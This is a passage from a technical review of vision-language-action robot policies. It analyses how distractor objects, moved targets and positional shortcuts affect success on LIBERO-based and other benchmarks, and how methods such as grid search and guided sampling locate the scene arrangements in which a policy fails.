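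LIBERO-Plus seems to contradict all of these findings. Fei and colleagues added objects to LIBERO scenes and found only a marginal drop in success for five of their ten models: π0, π0-fast, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further training by trial and error. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 34.3% across all layout changes combined. Since added objects lowered it only marginally, nearly all of the loss must come from the scenes in which the target moved.

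In some recorded failures, the robot mistook a nearby distractor for the plate it was supposed to use, or hit an added object because it did not turn its arm. Still, the performance loss was marginal, much smaller than the halving in VLATest and MolmoSpaces-CommonSense.

The tests differ in two ways that could explain this.

| Test | What the policies had trained on | Where the target starts | Effect of distractors |
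|---|---|---|---|
| VLATest (Wang and colleagues) | Recordings of real robots | At a random place on the table | Four distractors halve average picking success |
| *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli and colleagues) | Recordings of the real robots that SIMPLER imitates | As in SIMPLER's own scenes | π0 loses a third of its success, SpatialVLA more than half |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense (Guru and colleagues) | Recordings of a real robot of the same type | In a different room and position each time | Five or more nearby objects cut success by more than half |
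| LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues) | Demonstrations of the same tasks in the same simulator | Almost exactly where it stood in training | Five of ten models lose little |

The target's fixed position more likely explains the small losses. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes the differences between LIBERO's training and test scenes as almost invisible to the human eye, so a policy can succeed by reaching for the usual place, whatever else is on the table. Losses are much larger when the target moves, which counts against Fei and colleagues' initial interpretation that the models have learned to attend to the target.

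Their experiments with instructions support the same conclusion. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero across the models tested, and the robot usually carried out the original task. For example, when asked for the butter, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. A policy that fetches the soup regardless of the instruction does not choose between objects, so a distractor cannot make that choice harder.

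Training on the test tasks could protect a policy in a different way, by teaching it exactly what the target looks like. If so, the protection should remain when the objects move. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this on π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Being-H0.5, which all score about 97% or more on LIBERO. It trains the policies on demonstrations of new tasks and then changes the scenes. One task is to clear rubbish, such as crumpled napkins and empty cans, from a desk that also holds a computer mouse and mugs.

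The researchers used only layouts that were new to the policies and measured the distractor grasp rate, the share of grasp attempts aimed at an object the robot should have left alone. The rate was substantial for all three policies. Task training had not taught them to tell the rubbish from the mouse well enough to cope when objects were in unfamiliar positions. In a simpler scene, where a red block had replaced the red apple the robot was supposed to pack, π0.5 correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials. So π0.5 can tell similar objects apart to some extent, but not reliably on a crowded desk.

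Spacing explains less of the drop in success, since distractors can do harm without crowding the target. In VLATest, success halved even though objects were at least 15 cm apart. Closer objects probably do more harm because they can also hide the target and block the gripper, but no experiment here varies the distance while keeping the policy and objects the same.

Task training could still be part of the explanation. The cleanest test would train two copies of one policy, one on demonstrations with the target in a fixed position and the other on demonstrations with the target all over the table. If only the first copy ignored added objects, and only while the target stayed in its training position, the fixed position would be the cause.

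Newer models have improved a little on LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0, trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, solved 1,206 of the 1,525 layout scenes, or 79.1%. Among the models from other teams that Fei and colleagues tested, the best reached 74.2%. ABot-M0's score combines added objects and moved targets, so it does not show which of the two the model handles better.

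### Whether different policies fail in the same scenes

The two studies that checked whether policies fail in the same scenes seem to disagree. Guru and colleagues found far more agreement between policies than chance would produce. Rasouli and colleagues emphasise that their policies succeed in different scenes, and that π0, CogACT and SpatialVLA together solve about 67%, although none of them solves more than 48% alone. The question matters because failures in the same scenes are probably caused by the scenes or by something the policies share, whereas if the failures occur in different scenes, a second policy could make up for the mistakes of the first.

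In MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, the three policies tended to succeed on the same scenes. All three solved 38 scenes, compared with about five expected by chance. The counts for all eight combinations of success and failure also differ from independence by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 264.3 with four degrees of freedom).

The same comparison is possible for *Distracted Robot*. If the three policies there had succeeded independently, at least one of them would have solved

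1 − (1 − 0.470)(1 − 0.480)(1 − 0.240) = 0.79,

or 79% of the scenes. The actual figure of 67% is lower, so these policies also tend to fail together. Rasouli and colleagues write that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0, but this does not fit their other numbers. Two policies that solve 47% and 48% of the scenes, and no more than 67% between them, must overlap in at least 28% of all scenes, which is 58% of CogACT's successes. The 45% may instead be a share of the scenes that at least one policy solved, in which case the numbers agree.

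A crude model puts both results on one scale. Suppose that a share x of the scenes is within reach of all three policies, that they succeed independently in those scenes, and that none of them can solve the rest. With individual success rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three succeed in a share

p₁p₂p₃ / x²

of the scenes, and at least one succeeds in a share

x[1 − (1 − p₁/x)(1 − p₂/x)(1 − p₃/x)].

The 38 joint successes in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense give x ≈ 0.34, and the 67% in *Distracted Robot* gives x ≈ 0.73. Both tests include some scenes that are hard for every policy, but that group is much larger in the furnished rooms.

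Guru and colleagues suspect that policies with quite different designs failed in similar ways because of their training data. All the policies were fine-tuned on DROID, where few recordings have four or more objects close to the target. But the three policies in *Distracted Robot* also shared their main robot data, and their failures overlapped less. The difference may come from the scenes. A MolmoSpaces target can be far from the robot, badly placed in the camera's view or partly covered by other objects, and any of these would make a scene hard for every policy. Rasouli and colleagues kept the camera and robot the same and removed the scenes with the worst occlusion, so fewer things made a scene hard for every policy.

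Combining policies would also fall short of the 67%, which an operator could reach only by knowing before the robot moved which policy would succeed. Letting the policies take turns is simpler, but a failed attempt can change the scene for the next policy, and π0 and CogACT each touched a distractor in more than 80% of their failed attempts.

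## What moving the objects does to a policy

If the mug stood on the left in every demonstration, a policy can score well by reaching left whenever the instruction mentions a mug. A policy with this positional shortcut can ignore an added distractor, such as a can, without recognising the mug. A test can detect the shortcut only if it moves the objects.

### Passing a test without finding the object

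Suppose a mug stands on the left and an apple on the right in every demonstration. The table below shows what three simple policies would grasp. One finds the named object in the camera image. Another has learned to link each name to a position, so that "mug" means left and "apple" means right. The last was trained only on the mug task and makes the same movement whatever the instruction.

| Test | Finds the object | Remembers a place for each name | Repeats one movement |
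|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, "pick up the mug" | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| The same, with a can added in the middle | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| Usual layout, "pick up the apple" | Apple | Apple | Mug |
| Mug and apple swapped, "pick up the mug" | Mug | Apple | Apple |
| Mug taken away, "pick up the mug" | Nothing | Empty air | Empty air |

All three policies pass the ordinary test. Adding the can does not affect the two that rely on memory, because they never compare objects. Both fail when the mug and the apple are swapped, but only the policy that repeats one movement fails when given a new instruction.

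A network can succeed with one movement per scene only if its training gave each scene a single task. LIBERO comes close to this. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from VLATest's) reports that LIBERO averages 2.6 tasks per scene and that most scenes have just one. When a scene has several instructions, the network has to use the words, but it can still link them to places instead of objects.

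Real policies rarely rely on memorised positions alone. A policy can move to roughly where the target was in training, then use camera images to guide the last few centimetres. It may therefore pass a test with small shifts but still pick up the wrong object when two objects swap places.

### Five objects and four levels of randomness

Emukpere and colleagues measured how much a policy depends on regular placement. Their simulated table held an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and every instruction had the form "grasp the mug". At three of the four difficulty levels, each object started somewhere inside its own region, which grew from 4 × 6 cm to 12 × 16 cm across those levels. At the hardest level, any object could start anywhere on the 35 × 50 cm table.

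The demonstrations came from a separate program that was given the exact position of every object and had learned to grasp by trial and error. It succeeded in 85% to 98% of its attempts, and the team kept only the successes, each 2.5 seconds long. They then trained a policy at each level and tested it for 100 rollouts, with placements drawn the same way as in training. A low score at the hardest level does not come from a mismatch between training and test, because that policy was trained with objects all over the table.

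The table gives percentages of rollouts. "Near target" means the gripper ended within 5 cm of the target object. The last column was calculated for comparison and shows how often a gripper would end that close if it always went to the middle of the target's region (or of the table).

| Policy | Placement area | Demonstrations | Success | Grasped anything | Near target | Near target without looking |
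|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | Similar to LIBERO | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 500 | 37 | 48 | 93 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 1,000 | 42 | 54 | 100 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 1,000 | 41 | 50 | 100 | 41 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 48 | 55 | 100 | 41 |
| SmolVLA | Whole table | 10,000 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | Whole table | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
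| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 60 | 41 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 18 | 22 | 67 | 41 |
| π0.5 | Whole table | 10,000 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| π0.5 | Whole table | 100,000 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 4 |

In a 4 × 6 cm region, the farthest corner is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 cm from the middle, so a blind reach always counts as near. In a 12 × 16 cm region, a circle of radius 5 cm covers only π · 5² / (12 · 16) = 41% of the area. (One of the five objects never moved at the smallest level. If it stayed fixed at the next two levels as well, the blind figures would be 79% and 53%.)

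SmolVLA ended near the target in all 100 rollouts with the largest regions. It could not have done this by moving to one memorised point, so it must have used its cameras to find the object within the region. When the object could be anywhere on the table and SmolVLA had no region to start from, it did no better than a gripper that always moves to the middle. Emukpere and colleagues describe smooth, confident movements towards seemingly arbitrary places, with an occasional lucky grasp.

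### Familiar objects in unfamiliar regions

The large fall on the whole table could be partly due to the wider area, which also makes each reach harder to learn. To remove this possible cause, Emukpere and colleagues ran a second experiment that returned to the small 4 × 6 cm regions. Each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two during the test. SmolVLA had therefore trained with every object and in every region, but not on the combinations used in the test.

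| Pairs of object and region | Success | Grasped anything | Near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The study's clearest evidence for a positional shortcut is SmolVLA's result on the held-out pairs. It ended near the target in 2% of rollouts, while a policy that picked one of the five objects at random and reached it would do so in about 20%. SmolVLA evidently went to regions where the target had stood in training, and in 31 rollouts it grasped something on the way, almost certainly the wrong object in most of them.

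SmolVLA's 100% success on familiar object-region pairs is harder to explain. Each object had three possible regions, so the model had to use visual information to choose the right one. If it could recognise a mug in three regions, it should have had some success in the other two. It may have learned whole arrangements instead. If every region also held three of the five objects during training, there are only 12 or 13 ways to place all five. A network could learn where the mug is in each of these without learning what a mug looks like.

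### What happens with a single object

Emukpere and colleagues also varied the number of objects on the fully random table, using SmolVLA and 10,000 demonstrations.

| Objects on the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Grasped anything | 24% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
| Near target | 38% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The paper concludes that the policy can grasp and that its failures with several objects come from choosing the target. The results only partly support this. With one object there is no target to choose, yet SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of rollouts. Most of the drop from 90% success on the easiest level to 2% on the hardest therefore occurs before a second object is added.

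Adding a second object lowers SmolVLA's performance more than a random choice between the two would explain. If SmolVLA located objects as well as it did with one and picked between the two at random, it would succeed in about 7.5% of rollouts and end near the target in 19%. It actually succeeded in 2% and ended near the target in 4%. It seems to have stopped locating objects at all. This fits the rise in accidental grasps from two objects to five, since an arm that ignores the objects hits one more often on a fuller table.

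### Ten times as many demonstrations

Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did very little to improve success. In whole-table layouts, SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. In layouts with regions, success rose by 5 to 8 points. None of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce in 100 rollouts. The largest, π0.5's rise from 10% to 18%, is about 1.6 standard errors.

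Emukpere and colleagues call π0.5's gains on the whole table small but consistent, because reaching and grasping improved along with success. But all three measures come from the same rollouts, so their agreement adds little evidence. The rollouts provide weak evidence that the instruction had some influence. π0.5 grasped something in 15 rollouts and ended up holding the right object in 6, compared with about 3 expected from random choice. Random choice would produce 6 or more about 6% of the time.

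The team conclude that data alone does not repair the link between words and objects, but their training settings make this uncertain. The appendix gives a default of 30,000 training steps with 128 samples each, or 3.84 million samples. The larger dataset contains about 5 million time steps (100,000 demonstrations of 50 steps), so at those settings the network did not finish one pass through it. With 10,000 demonstrations, it made nearly eight passes. The experiment shows that more varied data does not help when the amount of training stays the same, but a longer run on the larger dataset might have produced better results.

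### How far two models support a general claim

π0.5's results raise a different doubt. With the largest regions and 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 10% of rollouts and the much smaller SmolVLA in 41%, although π0.5 scores ten points higher on LIBERO. It ended near the target in 60% of rollouts and grasped anything at all in only 11%. That pattern is a failure to grasp, not a failure to choose, and it runs against the paper's own thesis that grasping survives while choosing breaks down.

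The fine-tuning is the most likely cause of π0.5's low scores. Emukpere and colleagues froze its vision encoder and trained only the part of the network that produces actions, so the encoder could not adapt to the simulator's images. Computing limits also kept them from running π0.5 on the two easier levels. A score near 90% with small regions would have shown that the fine-tuning works and that greater randomness causes the drop at harder levels. Without that result, π0.5's low scores are weak evidence about shortcuts.

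The firm evidence for a shortcut comes from the held-out test, which used only SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model trained on one grasping task with one software library. It shows that a policy can learn locations instead of objects under ordinary training. Finding out whether larger policies commonly do this requires tests on other models, and most of those tests start from LIBERO.

### Moving the target in LIBERO scenes

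Unlike the policies in the four-level experiment, the policies in these tests were trained on LIBERO's nearly fixed layouts and encountered moved objects only at test time. Little in their training required them to learn more than where the objects usually were.

In LIBERO-Plus, moving the target hurt several models much more than adding objects did. Fei and colleagues give the separate scores only in a chart, but the combined layout scores allow a rough estimate. UniVLA solved 34.3% of all layout scenes, although adding objects lowered its score only marginally. Scenes that only added objects must therefore be at most about 38% of the total, or UniVLA would have scored higher. π0 had a combined score of 70.4%, so it must still have solved more than half of the scenes with a moved target, though this is a serious drop from 94.2%.

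In the same paper's tests with blank and replaced instructions, the robots mostly carried out the original task anyway, which also fits a policy that repeats one movement per scene. Success without an instruction dropped significantly only on the suite of long tasks, and Fei and colleagues attribute this drop to a greater need for guidance in those tasks.

*LIBERO-PRO* moves the objects farther and reports much worse results. It tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 rollouts per task. When objects changed position in the Goal suite, the success rate was 0 for both OpenVLA and π0, and 0.38 for π0.5. A graph of success against displacement shows OpenVLA and π0 at zero beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 still has some success up to about 0.4 units. The paper does not define the unit. If it is the simulator's metre, OpenVLA and π0 fail completely once the object is more than 20 cm from its usual place,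 which is several times the variation in their training.

The size of the move probably explains most of the gap between π0's two results. LIBERO-Plus keeps the target in the same relation to its neighbours, so a policy that heads for the location it learned in training and adjusts using camera images can often still reach it.

*LIBERO-PRO* also describes more dramatic failures. The robot was told to put the salad dressing in the basket, and when the experimenters removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, it took the soup. It also carried out the original task when the instruction read "xxx". The paper gives no failure counts for these examples, and they are weaker evidence than the tests with moved objects. In every demonstration the target was present and the robot grasped it, so the network never learned to leave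 objects alone when the target is absent. Even a policy that does look for the bottle might grasp at something when the bottle is missing. When the bottle has only been moved, the robot can still do the task, so reaching for the old place is clearly a mistake.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* also finds that high-scoring models fail to respond when the meaning of a task changes, yet break down under trivial changes to the surroundings. Some newer papers report separate scores for position changes. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol with 200 rollouts per suite and type of change, enough to measure a rate near 40% to within about 7 points.

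### Larger shifts and swapped places

LIBERO-X changes the training as well as the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, steering the robot with a virtual-reality headset. Each scene has six tasks on average, so a policy can no longer succeed by learning one movement per scene. The researchers fine-tuned five models on these demonstrations and tested them at five levels of difficulty, with ten rollouts per task.

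The first three levels concern layout. Level 1 shifts the objects slightly, and level 2 shifts them over a wider area. Level 3 changes their relative positions, for example by swapping the target with a distractor, and also adds irrelevant objects. (The last two levels add new colours, sizes and wordings.)

| Policy | Level 1: small shifts | Level 2: larger shifts | Level 3: swaps and added objects |
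|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% |
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% |

The average falls by 9.8 points from level 1 to level 2 and by 12.7 from level 2 to level 3, the largest drop between neighbouring levels. A policy that had memorised where objects sit would fail in this way, since a swap puts the wrong object where the right one used to be. But level 3 also adds objects, which may account for part of the drop, and the paper does not test the swaps alone.

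One small group of tasks isolates the problem better. Their instructions identify a destination by distance, such as the plate nearest to the robot. With no time limit, π0.5 completed 51% of these rollouts at level 1, 34% at level 2 and 1% at level 3. GR00T N1.5 completed 22% at level 3, so at least some of the tasks were possible. π0.5 may have learned which plate was usually nearest in a given scene instead of comparing distances.

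Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute π0.5's lead to its broad pretraining, which included web data, but they also trained it more heavily than π0, so the ranking needs some caution. They updated all of π0.5's parameters, using 256 samples per step. For π0, they used 32 samples per step and LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. Both models trained for 30,000 steps, so π0.5 processed eight times as many samples.

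### Policies that do follow the object

Low scores on LIBERO-X are partly due to its time limit. Each rollout ends after 1.1 times the average human completion time, so a robot that hesitates too long on the way to a moved object fails even if it would have reached the object with more time. Without the limit, π0.5 does much better on tasks with a single action.

| π0.5, single-action tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
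|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times human time | 70.9% | 59.8% | 42.4% |
| No time limit | 89.9% | 79.7% | 63.7% |

Given enough time, π0.5 keeps nearly 90% of its level 1 success rate when the shifts get larger, and about 70% when objects also swap positions. A policy that had only memorised one position for each object could not do this. But some of this success comes from trial and error. In one rollout, the instruction was to put the large light grey bowl in a wooden tray, and the robot put in another grey bowl, then a blue one, and finally the right one. Counting that as a success is generous if the task is meant to test whether the robot chooses correctly, rather than just whether the bowl ends up in the tray.

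The layout scores in LIBERO-Plus also vary with the scenes in the training data. In the Spatial suite, the robot always moves a black bowl to a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. Nine of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested had their best layout score on this suite. π0 scored 89.1% on Spatial and 44.7% on Goal, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.9% and 59.1%. Seeing the same bowl in many places may have taught the models to look for it. The suite is also easier because the generator can move the bowl only a little.

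Training on varied placements does not guarantee success, as SmolVLA's results on the whole table show. But π0.5 did much better on LIBERO-X, where the team trained the whole network, than in Emukpere and colleagues' experiment, where its vision encoder stayed frozen. The tasks and scenes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a policy needs both varied placements in its training data and a vision encoder that is trained with the rest of the network.

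Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to varied movements rather than the amount of data. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at level 1 after training on their 2,520 demonstrations, but only 0.9% after training on more than 20,000 from LIBERO-Plus, which reuse the movements recorded for the original LIBERO. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the smaller set contains the scenes and tasks that the test is based on.

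## Searching for the arrangements that cause failure

The tests so far draw scenes at random or take them from a fixed list, then average the results, which can hide a small region where a policy nearly always fails. Suppose a policy fails 90% of the time when a distractor stands on one patch covering 2% of the table, and 5% of the time when it stands anywhere else. The overall failure rate is only 6.7%. A hundred random scenes put the distractor on the patch twice on average, with a 13% chance of never putting it there. Two failures on the patch would be hard to tell apart from the five or so elsewhere.

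Testing more random scenes finds more failures, but slowly. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a Go2, a four-legged robot, whose controller fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, random testing takes roughly 2,800 rollouts to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred. Manipulation policies fail far more often overall, but a particular kind of failure can still be rare.

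A search looks directly for arrangements that make a policy fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any scene in which the system fails, most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real use, and failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails overall. Most searches on robot foundation policies do falsification.

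### Costly rollouts that only pass or fail

Searches work best with graded feedback. In driving software tests, testers can use the smallest distance between two cars to tell which of two scenes came closer to a crash, even if neither ended in one. A robot rollout usually gives only a pass or a fail. Each rollout also requires many simulation steps and many runs of a large network, and repeating the same scene can give a different result.

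*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives a changed scene a higher score the more the robot's commands differ from its commands in the original scene. Because a robot may take a different route and still succeed, a failure adds a large bonus to the score.

Another idea is to replace the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on 60 pairs of scenes that differed in an object's position, orientation or size. The models incorrectly predicted which changes made a policy less reliable, and underestimated how sensitive policies were to the changes. A search guided by their predictions could therefore miss arrangements that cause failure.

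### Moving one distractor around the table

An, He and colleagues (2026) use the plainest kind of search in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They keep the target, the instruction, the robot's starting pose and the camera fixed, and change only the position of one distractor. A positional blind spot is a connected region where the distractor raises the failure rate well above its average over the table. If p(z) is the failure rate with the distractor at position z, and p̄ is the average over all positions, the blind spots are the regions where

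p(z) ≥ p̄ + δ,

for some chosen margin δ.

The search has four steps.

1. It divides the area where the distractor can stand into 7 × 7 cells.
2. It places the distractor at 20 random positions in each cell and runs the policy once from each, which takes 980 rollouts.
3. It scores each cell by how strongly the results suggest a higher failure rate there than on the rest of the table.
4. It keeps the seven cells with the highest scores. Neighbouring cells among them count as one blind spot.

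The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the results. One is that the policy has the same failure rate p wherever the distractor stands. The other is that it has one rate, p₁, when the distractor is in the cell and another, p₂, when it is outside. With c failures in n rollouts inside the cell and C failures in N rollouts outside, the score is

LLR = c ln(p₁/p) + (n − c) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p)] + C ln(p₂/p) + (N − C) ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p)].

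Suppose the policy fails in 12 of 20 rollouts in one cell and in 288 of the other 960. Then p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and p = 300/980, or about 0.306. The four terms are

8.08 − 4.41 − 5.82 + 5.90 = 3.75.

The results are about 43 times as likely with the two rates as with the single one, since e^3.75 is about 43. This ratio overstates the evidence somewhat, because two adjustable rates always fit at least as well as one. The test is one-sided, so a cell scores zero if the policy fails less often there than elsewhere.

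Counting failures would select the same seven cells as the formula. Every cell gets 20 rollouts and the total number of failures is fixed, so among cells with above-average failure rates, more failures always mean a higher score. The formula would matter if some cells had more rollouts than others, because 3 failures in 5 rollouts are much weaker evidence than 12 in 20.

### Chance findings among 49 cells

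With 49 cells, some may look dangerous by luck. If the policy fails 30% of the time wherever the distractor stands, a given cell has a 0.5% chance of 12 or more failures in 20 trials, but the chance that at least one of the 49 reaches 12 is about 22%.

The search also has no minimum score, so it always returns seven cells. On that uniform table, the seven cells with the highest measured failure rates would average about 46%, although the true rate in each is 30%. New rollouts in those cells would reveal this gap.

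A strict cut-off would often miss cells with high failure rates. A simple correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm across the table below 5% requires 14 failures in a cell. A cell with a true failure rate of 60% would reach that number only a quarter of the time.

However, most of the blind spots in the study are too strong to be flukes. To check the search, An and colleagues also mapped each policy on a much finer 14 × 14 grid, using about ten times as many rollouts, or roughly 50 per square. They then measured Moran's I on each map, which is near zero when high scores are scattered at random and rises towards one when neighbouring squares have similar scores. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 for the five policies on LIBERO, which is more clustering than chance failures would produce.

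The published scores also give a rough idea of how severe the blind spots are. π0.5 has a log-likelihood ratio of 950 on LIBERO. If that figure compares its whole blind spot with the rest of the fine map, π0.5 failed about 90% of the time with the distractor inside the blind spot and 24% with it outside. A cell with 18 failures in 20 is very unlikely to arise by chance when the average failure rate is 31%. The pattern was much weaker for the version of π0.5 trained for VLA-Arena, another set of simulated tasks. That version had a similar overall failure rate of 36%, but a ratio of only 56 and a Moran's I of 0.21.

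### Checking the search against a finer map

An and colleagues compared their search with a random search and an adaptive one. All three used 980 rollouts per policy and returned seven cells. The random search placed the distractor anywhere on the table. The adaptive search ran five rollouts in each cell, then used the rest on the ten cells that looked worst.

Each search received an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of the returned area that belongs to a blind spot on the fine map) with recall (the share of the blind-spot area that the search returned). The mean score was 0.678 for the even search, 0.410 for random sampling and 0.500 for adaptive sampling.

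Each search cell covers four squares of the fine map, so seven cells cover 28 squares. Combining this total with the published precision and recall gives the number of blind-spot squares each policy had and the number the even search found.

| Policy | Blind-spot squares, of 196 | Found by the even search | F1, even | F1, random | F1, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
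| π0.5 | 22 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41 | 26 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA | 8 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| VLA-Adapter | 21 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The search scores low on UniVLA because it must return a fixed number of squares, 28. It found all 8 squares of UniVLA's blind spot but also had to return 20 others, so it could not score above 0.44. For OpenVLA-OFT, 28 squares are too few to cover a blind spot of 41. A rule that let the number of squares vary would suit both policies better.

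The adaptive search probably misses blind spots in its first stage. A cell with a 60% failure rate has about a one-in-three chance of showing two or fewer failures in five rollouts, and is then unlikely to be among the ten cells that get more rollouts. The weak result for random sampling is harder to explain. Random sampling gives each cell about 20 rollouts, usually give or take four or five, so it should do almost as well as the even search. An and colleagues attribute the gap to cells with too few rollouts, but they do not explain how the random search ranked its cells, and the scores have no error bars.

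They chose the 7 × 7 grid after trying five sizes on π0.5, where it scored 0.84 and the others scored between 0.52 and 0.69. This choice slightly favours the method, because π0.5 is also one of the policies in the comparison and, of the five grids, only 7 × 7 lines up with the 14 × 14 map. Without π0.5, the means are 0.64 for the even search, 0.48 for adaptive sampling and 0.37 for random, so the order stays the same.

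The fine map is also only an estimate. The Kneedle algorithm placed the edge of each blind spot at the point where the ranked scores started to level off. A high F1 score therefore means that the results of a small experiment matched those of a larger one that used the same kind of score.

### High risk compared with what

With one distractor on the table, the policies' overall failure rates ranged from 15% for UniVLA on LIBERO to 58% for OpenVLA-OFT on VLA-Arena. The study does not report failure rates for the same scenes without the distractor, so these figures do not show how much the distractor contributed. Four of the policies normally fail in only 3% to 6% of LIBERO rollouts, which suggests that the distractor raised failure rates considerably on that benchmark. But those averages cover many tasks, and the scenes in this study may be harder than most.

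The definition of a blind spot does not use that baseline either, because it compares each position with the average over the table. A policy that fails 5% of the time on a clear table and 50% of the time wherever a distractor is placed would have no blind spots. A policy that fails 5% of the time with the distractor in most places and 40% of the time with it in one corner would have an obvious blind spot, yet be much safer. Twenty extra rollouts without the distractor would distinguish the two policies and use 2% of the search budget.

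Some blind spots may be places where the distractor physically blocks the arm. Obstruction cannot be the whole explanation, since blind spots differed in size and location between policies, and people could steer the robot to success with the distractor inside them. An and colleagues used these people's demonstrations for further training. Still, two policies that approach the target along different paths could run into the same object at different positions, so the maps alone do not show whether the distractor blocked the arm or confused the policy.

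Each map also applies to only one arrangement. If the target moves 10 cm, the blind spot may move with it, stay where it is or disappear. Repeating the search for ten target positions and ten distractors would take 98,000 rollouts per task.

### Learning where to test next

A search over many kinds of scene can't cover them all evenly. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model on the rollouts so far and uses it to choose the next scene. The model's only inputs are the object's type, position and orientation. The model is either a decision tree, which sorts scenes through a series of yes-or-no questions, or a random forest, which combines 150 such trees. Both take much less compute than a rollout.

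The first algorithm repeats these steps until it has run a set number of scenes.

1. It generates a group of random candidate scenes.
2. It ranks them by their distance from the nearest scene already tested, with the most unfamiliar first.
3. It runs the first candidate that the small model predicts will fail. If the model predicts no failures, it runs the most unfamiliar candidate.
4. It adds the result to its records and retrains the model.

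Until the tests have produced at least one success and one failure, the algorithm has nothing to train on, so it picks the most unfamiliar scene.

The second algorithm, which always uses a random forest, draws some candidates from near earlier failures and the rest from anywhere. It gives each candidate the score

α · p_fail + (1 − α) · d,

where p_fail is the predicted chance of failure and d is the distance to the nearest tested scene, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight α is i/N for scene i of N, up to a maximum of 0.85. Take a familiar scene with p_fail = 0.8 and d = 0.2, and an unfamiliar one with p_fail = 0.3 and d = 0.9. At scene 50 of 200, α is 0.25 and the scores are 0.35 and 0.75, so the algorithm explores the unfamiliar scene. At scene 170, α is 0.85 and the scores are 0.71 and 0.39, so it runs the likely failure.

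Kanwal and colleagues tested four policies on the "pick up" task in SIMPLER, with 200 scenes per run and ten runs of each method. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the policy failed.

| Policy | Random scenes | Most unfamiliar scenes | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

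Choosing unfamiliar scenes made almost no difference by itself, so nearly all of the gain came from the predictions. For GR00T N1.6, the guided search found about 131 failures per run instead of 71. OpenVLA failed in nearly every scene, so there was no need to search for failures.

Many of the extra failures were probably similar to ones that random testing also found. For GR00T N1.6, the number of failures rose by more than 80%, but the share of positions covered by failed rollouts rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. The small model can also raise the failure rate by learning something uninteresting, such as that a spoon is hard to grip or that one edge of the table is hard to reach.

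Each scene in this study held one object, drawn from a set of seven. The results therefore concern the target's type and placement and do not show how well the method would find distractors that cause failure. Each distractor adds a type, position and orientation, and a small model would have to learn how these interact from the same 200 rollouts.

### Working backwards from the outcome

RoboLab's sensitivity analysis doesn't hunt for individual failures. Yang and colleagues vary a scene at random, record which rollouts succeed, and ask which settings the successful rollouts had in common. Write θ for the settings, such as the target's distance from the robot, and x for the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

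p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ).

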